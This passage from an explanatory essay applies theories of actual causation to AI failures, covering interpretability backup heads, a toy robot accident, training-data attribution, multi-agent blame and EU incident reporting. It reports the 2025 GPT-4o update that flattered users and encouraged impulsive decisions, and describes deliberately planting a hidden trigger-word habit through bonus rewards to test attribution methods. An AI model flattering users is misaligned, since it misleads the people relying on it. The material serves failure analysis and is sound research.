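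The choice can greatly change the results. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 medium, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.15. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a task where the original and altered texts differed by a single word.

Even patching in both directions misses a backup that is completely idle. Its output on the original text is its resting output, so restoring it does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that while the main components work, an idle backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component, with the same activation, the same slope and the same ablation effect. Their method therefore compares two ablations of each head u:

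score of u = (effect of removing u once the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing u from the intact model)

In GPT-2 small, the score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead did similar damage, but the score then no longer helped find these backups, so the score depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed.

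The method requires the investigator to know the main heads already. Evidence from other settings is also weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the score with a direct measure of repair in twelve further tests. The two agreed in direction in eleven, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Backups or counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) think that a backup responds all along, whereas the account above assumes that it waits and then switches on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found in each model one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They gradually weakened this core's signal instead of deleting it. The dose λ is 1 when the core has its actual value, −1 when it has its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between.

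If a component only switched on when the core failed, its contribution to the verdict would stay flat until the signal was weak enough and then rise. They found straight lines:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is a fixed slope. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components downstream of the core, and 68 had a reliable slope. In 52 of these, which they call counterweights, γ was negative, so the contribution rose steadily as the core weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name-completing circuit followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

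Both accounts give the same verdict on the core. An investigator can freeze the counterweight at its actual value, remove the core's signal, and see the effect that the counterweight would otherwise have masked. But the description of the second component changes. In case 3 the agent learned nothing from the later phase of training, whereas a counterweight was affecting the output during the actual run, often by pushing against it, so a report that called it dormant would be wrong.

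Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of question and one word of the answer, so their rule may not cover every backup. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In Pythia-410M, a small model, backup heads contributed more after researchers ablated the heads that retrieve information. Cutting only the direct input from those heads to the backups did not produce this rise, so the backups must have responded to something that reached them by another route.

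### Causes that operate at the same time

Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, the pattern of case 2, in a large language model. When several components act in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each component's contribution can be measured.

More recent evidence suggests that trained networks contain backup components. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), switching off single units that distinguish function words from content words barely changed the model's predictions. The paper's explanation is that training had spread the feature over many units, and it recommends removing the feature from all of them at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) discusses methods that strip a network down to the connections a task needs. If several pathways can perform the task, small differences in the test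 texts can determine which of them survive, so two investigators may produce different diagrams of the same computation.

Some of what researchers call redundancy is not overdetermination. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, removing two related features together had 0.74 of the effect expected from removing each alone, and removing three had 0.59. Removing two sufficient causes together would have more effect than removing them separately, as it did for the GPT-2 heads, by a factor of 1.9. The Geneformer features look more like parts with overlapping effects, where removing one already does much of the damage.

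### The robot that does not brake

These experiments measure what components do across many texts. In *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, a position paper on robots controlled by large neural networks, Ko (2026) uses the 2015 definition to ask what caused a single accident. The causal model covers the whole episode, with every component at every time step, and a simulator computes how each action changes what the robot observes next. A question about the failure must specify which components to change (X), their new values (x′), which other components to freeze at their actual values (W), and which outcome to observe (Y).

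Ko sets four conditions for a well-posed question:

- X may include components at any time step, because errors can build up over an episode.
- Some history of observations must be able to produce the value x′. Otherwise the change might prevent the failure only by forcing the policy into a state that it never enters.
- The investigator must search for W in each incident. If she fixes it in advance, she may overlook causes that have backups.
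- Y must be the failure itself, judged over the whole simulated episode. The robot's next action is not enough.

Ko checked six families of existing methods against these conditions, and none met all four.

The toy example is a robot 2 metres from a person and moving towards them at 1 metre per second. It fails if it comes within 0.3 metres. Three components set its acceleration a:

a = −2h(1 − s) + g

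g = 4 × max(0, 1 − v)

The hazard signal h is 1 when a person is in view, and it triggers braking. The suppressor s blocks the braking while a task is active. The drive g speeds the robot up whenever its speed v is below 1. In the incident, h and s are both 1, so the robot never brakes or slows, and the drive never activates.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Breach at 1.7 s |
| Set s to 0 at the first step only | Full braking at first, but the breach comes only 0.1 s later |
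| Set s to 0 throughout | The robot settles at 0.5 m/s; breach at 3.3 s |
| Set s to 0 throughout and freeze g at 0 | No breach |

In the third row, the drive pushes back as the robot slows, until it balances the brake at v = 0.5, where −2 + 4(1 − v) = 0. Repairing the suppressor alone therefore only delays the breach. If the drive is also frozen at 0, its actual value throughout the incident, the robot stops after about a quarter of a metre, so the suppressor is an actual cause. One component changes and one stays frozen, so the suppressor's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

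The hazard signal is not a cause, since it has no effect while the suppressor is on. The idle drive is not a cause either, and here the second condition matters. If an investigator could set g to −2, the robot would stop, and the drive would become a but-for cause because it failed to act as a brake. But the equation for g does not allow negative values.

Common methods give conflicting answers about this robot. Decoding its internal states shows that it detected the person, but not why it failed to brake. Masking the person in the camera image changes nothing, because the suppressor blocks braking either way. Patching the suppressor for one step makes the robot brake hard, which looks like a fix to anyone who doesn't simulate the rest of the episode.

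As in case 3, the engineers have to fix both the cause and its backup.

Ko tested a toy system, not a real robot model. He wrote its equations himself, so he knew the right answer in advance, and he assumes a deterministic simulator that reproduces the incident faithfully. A real model may have millions of components, and deciding whether something is an actual cause is computationally very hard even when all the equations are known. Nobody would know the true cause of a naturally trained robot's failure, so there would be nothing to check a method's answer against. Ko suggests planting faults with known causes and backups in a network and seeing whether a method finds them. His toy example shows that methods can disagree even about a system with three components and no hidden parts, so better access to a network's internals would not be enough by itself to identify the cause of a failure.

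### Computing every cause of a prediction

A complete search for causes and contingencies is already possible for small problems. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, find every cause of a network's prediction under the 2015 definition. The candidate causes are input features, such as a loan applicant's income, rather than components of the network. The method takes as given a causal model of how these features depend on one another.

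In their example, a bank's network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the cut-off of 0.5. The applicant has high expenses and negative cash flow, but no unsecured exposure, meaning debt without enough security behind it. With low expenses, the score would have been 0.41, so the high expenses are a but-for cause. If we correct only the cash flow, the equations for this applicant produce unsecured exposure, which keeps the score high. If we correct the cash flow and hold exposure, which corresponds to the robot's drive, at its actual value, the score falls below the cut-off, so the negative cash flow is also a cause.

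Strobel and colleagues search for such causes by testing many contingencies at once, rather than trying every set of features with every set of frozen ones. For each candidate cause, their program leaves open which other features to freeze and calculates the highest and lowest outputs the network could give. If the prediction is unchanged across the whole range, the program discards all those contingencies. If the prediction changes across the whole range, it has found a cause. Otherwise it splits the contingencies by whether one more feature is frozen and repeats the calculation on each half. It tests smaller candidate causes first, so every cause it reports is minimal.

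The program finished every test with up to 28 features within the 180-second limit, while trying every combination stopped working beyond 20 features. At 30 features a third of the runs ran out of time, and at 34 all of them did. Network size, which ranged from 96 to 8,160 hidden units, made little difference. Of the 115 completed runs, 69 per cent had more than one minimal cause, 13 per cent had one, and 18 per cent had none.

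They also applied it to a network that selects American households receiving food assistance to be checked for errors in their benefits. The analysis took a median of 4.6 seconds per household. When the researchers ignored the dependencies between features, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9 per cent of the causes found were spurious according to their causal model. That result depends on the accuracy of the model, which they built from the programme's regulations. The test was also limited to binary features.

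This search would be hard to scale up to the parts of a network. An investigator can change each component, freeze it or leave it alone, so 28 components give 3²⁸ combinations, or about 2 × 10¹³. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small give more than 10⁶⁸. The search can discard most combinations without examining them, but its running time still rose steeply between 20 and 30 features. An investigator of a real network would first have to choose a few dozen components to test, and a completely idle backup is the kind she would be most likely to leave out.

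### States the network would never produce

The strongest reason to distrust these verdicts is that freezing a backup may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural states. Patching the first neuron's value from the first state into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Freezing a backup while altering the main component can likewise combine values that are each natural but never occur together.

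Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with those altered by three common methods and found a mismatch for each method. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid. The mismatch is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use, and these may produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Whether the mismatch is harmless depends partly on the claim the investigator wants to make.

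Ablation has the same problem. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their outputs with those from other texts. Ahmad and colleagues point out that zero can lie far outside a neuron's natural range, and how far depends on the text. *reward-lens* (2026), a tool for studying reward models, checks for this by recording the usual spread of each component's activations and flagging patched values that lie too far from it. It treats a flagged value as a concern if the patch also has a sizeable effect.

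Ko's second condition guards against unnatural values of the component that the investigator changes, but not of the components she freezes. No history of observations produces a slowed robot whose drive stays idle. If Ko applied the condition to the drive as well, the suppressor would no longer be a cause. Ranking situations by normality, as Halpern and Hitchcock propose, would also exclude the suppressor if it ranked impossible combinations as less normal than the actual one. So the objection can't simply become a rule, because it would remove the causes that freezing is meant to reveal. Ko accepts the unnatural state and says that a verdict weakens as the imagined episode becomes less like the real one.

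The drift does little harm in the toy robot, because the drive only adds a number to the acceleration and there is no hidden pathway for the odd combination to activate. A large network may have such pathways, so an investigator needs controls. When Gong and colleagues froze eight heads that their method had selected, the network lost 0.90 of the margin. Freezing eight random heads removed only 0.27, with wide variation between runs, so freezing as such probably doesn't explain the damage. An investigator can also weaken the main component gradually within its natural range, as Ahmad and colleagues did, and check that the effect grows smoothly.

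Repairing the robot gives a more direct test. The original policy cannot combine a working brake with a drive that stays idle near people, but engineers would be trying to build that combination. If they retrain the drive and the robot then stops in time, the retrained policy produces by itself the state that the investigator could only impose by freezing. If the robot still doesn't stop, either the frozen state was misleading or the retraining changed something else as well.

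## Whether developers and investigators can use the verdicts

Ko could work out what caused his toy robot's accident because the robot had three components and its simulator gave the same result every time. An investigator of a real system has many more candidates to test, and training the system again would probably produce a different policy. Even a sound verdict may not answer the question her company or a regulator is asking.

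### Searching for causes

Checking a cause is easy once somebody has worked out which variables to freeze. In case 3, where the agent had learned to run to the wall before the later phase of training began, we freeze G at 0, set R to 0 and solve the equations once. Working out that G is the variable to freeze is harder. An investigator who can freeze or leave alone each of twenty other variables has about a million combinations to try.

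Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause under his 2015 version is NP-complete. For problems in this class, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. If the candidate is a set of events, the investigator must also rule out every smaller set. The 2001 and 2005 versions are harder still in general, because each contingency must pass the extra tests in AC2(b).

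Those results describe the worst case, and approximate methods do much better on some models. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) describes a program that begins by changing one variable at a time. It keeps the changes that seem closest to preventing the outcome, adds one more changed or frozen variable to each, and tries again. In case 3, the first round would show that changing the policy or the deployment situation prevents the failure. Changing the reward alone would not prevent it, but in the second round the program could add the freeze on G, and the failure would disappear. The program would then skip any larger set of causes that includes the reward. The user has to supply the measure of "closest" for each problem, and there is no general method for constructing one.

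Their second program also needs the causal graph, the diagram of which variables directly affect which. It works backwards from the outcome, checking only the direct causes of what it has already found. They tested it on a security model in which several attackers try to get a computer's master key, with about eleven variables per attacker. With ten attackers, it found every cause in about 1.2 seconds, using about 60,000 evaluations of the model.

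The method depends heavily on the causal graph. On 300 small random models, it found every cause when the graph was right. With up to one arrow into each variable deleted, it solved only 40 per cent of the models, and with up to two deleted, 14 per cent. Adding false arrows only made it slower. So an investigator who isn't sure whether an early phase of training affected a later one should draw the arrow.

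*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with random sampling. The method randomly selects which candidates to change and which other variables to freeze, then runs the model once with the candidates changed and once with their actual values restored. For a yes-or-no outcome, the basic score is the share of draws in which the change removes the outcome and the restoration keeps it. In a test with a limit of 60 minutes per problem, trying every combination failed at about 17 variables. Sampling handled between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings, and gave the right attribution more than 85 per cent of the time for problems with up to about 60.

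The paper illustrates the score with a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects almost all women without a credit check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. If the program can hold the result of the credit check at its actual value, her gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Without that option, her gender scores 0.210 and her credit 0.240, although the bank most likely never checked her credit.

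A graded score depends on which variables the analyst allows the program to freeze. Suppose that in case 3 we change only the reward and freeze a random selection of other variables. If G is the only variable we may freeze, the failure disappears in half of the draws, and the reward scores 1/2. If we may also freeze H, the failure disappears only when we freeze G and not H, so the reward scores 1/4, even though the training is the same. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that uninformative draws can outweigh an informative one. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the score is above zero exactly when the candidate is an actual cause, so the list of variables affects the size of the score more than the verdict.

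For a training failure, though, computing the verdict is rarely the main obstacle. The small model has fewer than ten variables, and a laptop can try every combination immediately. Its equations are harder to test because they are claims about what training would produce, so someone has to train an agent to check them. The 60,000 evaluations in the security model took about a second because each one only solved some equations. Evaluating a training failure by experiment would require another training run each time.

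There are also no known answers to check the verdicts against. Reyd and colleagues know of no real system that anyone has turned into a causal model with known actual causes.

### When another run gives another policy

Researchers can retrain a maze agent hundreds of times, but a company can't afford to retrain a large language model to test each suspected cause. It can estimate the effect of a training stage without retraining, though with the errors described earlier, or it can retrain a smaller model instead. The smaller model may mislead it, since the one-sided answers that Mishra and colleagues used badly harmed Qwen2.5-1.5B but did little harm to the larger Qwen2.5 models.

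Retraining also gives different results from one run to the next. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, measured this in a small Qwen model. Ten examples first taught the model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a random half of the eligible answers received a bonus reward if they contained QZXBT. Three runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that answered QZXBT on 100, 40 and 70 per cent of 20 test prompts.

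In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal applied the but-for test to the answers that had earned the bonus. Retraining without them lowered the rate of QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Retraining without an equal number of other answers changed nothing. The bonus answers therefore made a difference in every run, but the size of their effect varied more than twofold.

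Developers would like to find such answers without retraining. Attribution methods try to do this by comparing gradients, which describe how a piece of training pushes the model's weights. They flag an answer as a likely cause if it pushed the weights in the direction that makes QZXBT more likely. Nautiyal's test kit, BehaviorTrace, checks these methods against the planted cause. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to QZXBT, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. On two of the three seeds, it matched or beat the best method that targeted the habit.

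Picking out individual answers was even less reliable. The table gives the probability, corrected for the answers' fluency, that each score ranked an answer containing QZXBT above one without it. Random ranking would give 0.5.

| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

An investigator who had only seed 0 would conclude that size identifies the responsible answers and direction doesn't, while one who had only seed 1 would conclude the opposite. The seed 1 conclusion would also be unreliable, because when Nautiyal generated new answers from that model, the score for direction fell to 0.526, too close to chance to distinguish from it. One signal, the gradient of the QZXBT token alone, held on all three seeds. The study may not show how well these methods work on a natural failure, because it covers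 one small model with a deliberately planted habit and scored newly generated answers instead of the ones used in training.

If retraining gives varying results, the but-for test can only give a probability. Suppose that the agent misses the coin in 90 of 100 runs with one-sided levels and in 30 of 100 runs with varied levels. Now imagine matching each run with the one that would have happened with the other kind of levels and the same random numbers. At most 30 of the 90 failures would have happened anyway, so the one-sided levels made the difference in at least 60. They can't have made the difference in more than 70, because only 70 of the runs with varied levels succeed. If the agent under investigation is a typical one of the 90, the probability that the levels were a but-for cause of its failure lies between 60/90 and 70/90, or about 0.67 and 0.78. Pearl's name for this quantity is the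 *probability of necessity*. With failure rates p for the actual set-up and q for the alternative, it satisfies

(p − q)/p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − q)/p

with both limits cut off at 0 and 1. If the rates had been 40 and 30 per cent, the range would run from 0.25 to 1, which is almost no answer at all. More runs would measure p and q better, but they would not narrow that range.

If training is exactly repeatable, the investigator can rerun it with the original random numbers and varied levels. This gives her a yes or no about this agent, but the answer may be fragile, since shuffling the order of the levels might have reversed it.

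A few clean runs are also weak evidence that a repair worked. If the repaired set-up still fails 30 per cent of the time, three runs in a row will all be clean about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). A team needs nine clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Some methods turn the probability back into a yes-or-no verdict. For models with random noise, Reyd and colleagues count a change as preventing the outcome if it lowers the outcome's probability below a threshold. In their noisiest test, a threshold of 0.30 led to the right set of causes in about 70 per cent of models, while a threshold of 0.15 did so in under 40 per cent. Their program can't find the right threshold by itself.

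### Where investigators have used the theories

The most ambitious application is to groups of AI agents that send one another instructions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) starts with a tamper-evident record in which every agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. When something goes wrong, the system first applies a gate that removes any message whose intended effect never contributed to the outcome. A similar gate would remove the one-sided levels in case 3, because the agent learned nothing in the later phase.

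The system next grades the remaining messages, along with omissions such as a stop order that a supervisor should have sent. It uses the 2015 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition and the later formula for degree of responsibility, 1/(|X| + |W|). Then it replays the episode with the supposed cause changed and the frozen messages held at their actual values. It reports the cause only if the risk of the bad outcome falls by a set margin. The final report also lists each agent's duties and whether the agent broke them.

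Du and Chen tested this on a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier that worked together on school maths problems. They measured how far each method's grades were from the true ones:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| But-for test on one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values (average contribution across all groups of suspects) | 0.223 |
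| Audita, given the right answer to the problem | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the right answer | 0.159 |

The system's error is less than a third of the language model's, but the improvement came from rules about each agent's duties, not from the 2015 definition. Without those rules, the system did no better than the but-for test. Du and Chen used the same kind of rules to work out the true grades. In 138 of 145 failures, the aggregator shared responsibility with a solver because it had a duty that, if met, would have prevented the wrong answer. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable flipped in 69.8 per cent of cases.

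They also built over a thousand simulated robot accidents with planted causes, including redundant, preempted and missing ones. The full system gave the true grades every time. Without duties, its average error was 0.367, slightly worse than the 0.303 of the best language-model judges. But on 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed nobody, while the judges named someone in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

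Reaching these verdicts requires a system that gives exactly the same output on every replay. Its weights and random seeds must be fixed, and it must process one request at a time, because processing several together changes how the computer rounds numbers. For a model that a company hosts elsewhere, repeated replays give only a statistical estimate. The amount of computation doubles with each additional possible cause, so a one-second time limit allows for about eight.

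The advantage disappears without replay. The usual benchmark for this task, Who&When, consists of 184 logs that nobody can rerun. Du and Chen report that the best published judges on it name the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent. A cut-down version of their system, which only reads the log, named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, compared with 41 to 51 per cent for judges running on the same language model.

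Simulators make it easy to replay a failure. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses one to explain crashes of a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. The method searches for the smallest set of obstacles that would still make the car crash in the same way if all the others were removed. To guard against wrong answers, it excludes any obstacle that the car's sensor never registered. It also requires the car to hit the same obstacle as before, because removing one obstacle can replace the original crash with a different one.

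The study covered 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles. Trying every set of obstacles took a median of 64 simulations with 6 obstacles and 1,152 with 15. A second method first estimates each obstacle's degree of responsibility from random trials, then tests the most responsible ones first. With 200 trials, it took a median of 399 simulations for 15 obstacles, and its explanations had the same median size as those from the full search. With 6 obstacles it was slower than the full search, because the trials used more simulations than they saved.

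The explanations list obstacles that were enough for a crash, and Elimelech and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which removals would prevent it. More importantly, they do not consider the car's controller as a possible cause. In terms of the CoinRun model, they vary the deployment situation T and take the policy P as given.

An earlier paper, *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023), did test whether the policy itself, a learned controller, caused a failure. It treats the controller as a table of inputs and outputs. The method divides the possible inputs into small cells, makes each cell a variable whose value is the controller's output there, and shrinks the cells until the simplified controller fails in the same way as the real one. It then searches for a minimal set of cells whose outputs caused the failure under Halpern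 and Pearl's definition.

Finding the cause also gives developers a repair, because the search has to find other outputs for the responsible cells that would prevent the failure. If the search finds nothing, developers can conclude with high confidence that the controller wasn't the cause. Researchers tested the method on a standard control problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The guarantee covers only one starting position, so a repaired controller could still fail from another.

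None of these projects identifies a reward function as the cause of a failure. They identify messages, obstacles and entries in a controller's table, all of which an investigator can change and replay in a simulator, whereas changing a reward function requires retraining. BehaviorTrace comes closest because its planted cause is a flawed bonus, but Nautiyal already knew about the bonus and used it to test methods that identify individual answers as causes.

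### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Developers explain reward failures in public without using this theory. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they might have been enough to make the model sycophantic.

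OpenAI gave the most detail about a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

"Together" can mean several things, and the theories distinguish them. Suppose that there were exactly three changes and that the model becomes sycophantic if enough of them are present:

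| Changes needed | But-for causes | Causes under the 2015 version | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | each change | each change | 1 |
| Any two | none | each pair | 1/2 |
| Any one | none | all three as a set | 1/3 |

If all three changes were necessary, OpenAI could have prevented the problem by dropping any one of them. If two were enough, dropping only the ratings would not have prevented it. The company's wording fits the first row best, but it also fits the second. It doesn't rule out the last row either, because OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before release, so a change could look beneficial alone and still cause the problem. To tell the rows apart, the company would have to train the update again without one change and then without two, and it mentions no such runs in its account.

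The claim about the ratings would be more precise if it named a contrast case. Using the ratings at the chosen weight may have caused the sycophancy compared with leaving them out, but not compared with using them at half that weight. OpenAI's account also leaves out many possible causes. For example, a stronger main reward signal might have prevented the failure, but nobody would normally call the signal's strength a cause, because it was part of the usual recipe and the three changes were new. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations by normality explains this choice.

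How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on what it believed before the release. Its automated tests and user trials had gone well, which lowers the probability it would have given to a failure. However, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. Its blame is higher if we judge it by what it would have believed after following up those remarks.

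### What European law asks about causes

Once the rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act apply, companies that provide such systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to harms such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Article 73 requires providers to report as soon as they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If somebody has died, they must report as soon as they suspect a causal link, and no later than 10 days after learning of the incident.

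The causal link is between the system and the harm, so a provider doesn't need to know whether the reward or the training data produced the behaviour before it reports. The Act doesn't define a causal link, which could matter when a harm had two sufficient causes. Suppose an AI system and a doctor independently make the same fatal mistake. The system didn't cause the death under the but-for test, but it did under the 2001 and 2005 versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition. The phrase "reasonable likelihood" lowers the standard of proof but doesn't settle which test the provider should use.

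After the report, the provider has to investigate and assess the risk. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Fine-tuning a faulty model could affect that evaluation, so a careful provider would keep a copy of the original. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but a deployed system's log records how the system was used, not how it was trained, so it would not help an investigator tell case 3 from case 2.

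### Repair, blame and classification

A developer who wants to repair a system needs to know what would happen if she changed it, and she can find out with the but-for test, provided she also tests changes in combination. The history matters much less, since cases 2 and 3 need the same repairs. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT by going back to the previous model, without knowing which changes were to blame. It needed to know more only when it had to decide which changes to keep for the next update. The sets that the 2015 version picks out show a developer which changes to make together, unless there is also a backup to repair, as in case 3.

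She also has to test the repair she plans to make, because fine-tuning the finished model may not undo a failure that better training data would have prevented, as happened with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Blame is different because it depends on the history. If one team wrote the flawed reward in case 3 and another made the one-sided levels, neither team caused the failure under the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl's definition and the NESS test with strong sufficiency both identify the first team as a cause, and a verdict that didn't would be hard to defend. But these verdicts only establish who contributed. A manager or a court would also want to know what each team should have done and what it knew. Du and Chen's results suggest that what each team should have done often decides who is to blame. Degrees of responsibility don't help to divide the cost either, since they needn't add up to 1.

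To name the type of failure, an investigator has to check whether the reward function would have rewarded the bad behaviour and whether the training situations could have taught the right one. She can do both without a theory of actual causation, but the theories matter when she counts failures of each type, for example in a safety report. If she counts a failure as "reward misspecification" only when the flawed reward was a but-for cause, and as "goal misgeneralization" only when the one-sided data was, case 2 counts as neither. If being part of a cause under the 2015 version is enough, it counts as both.
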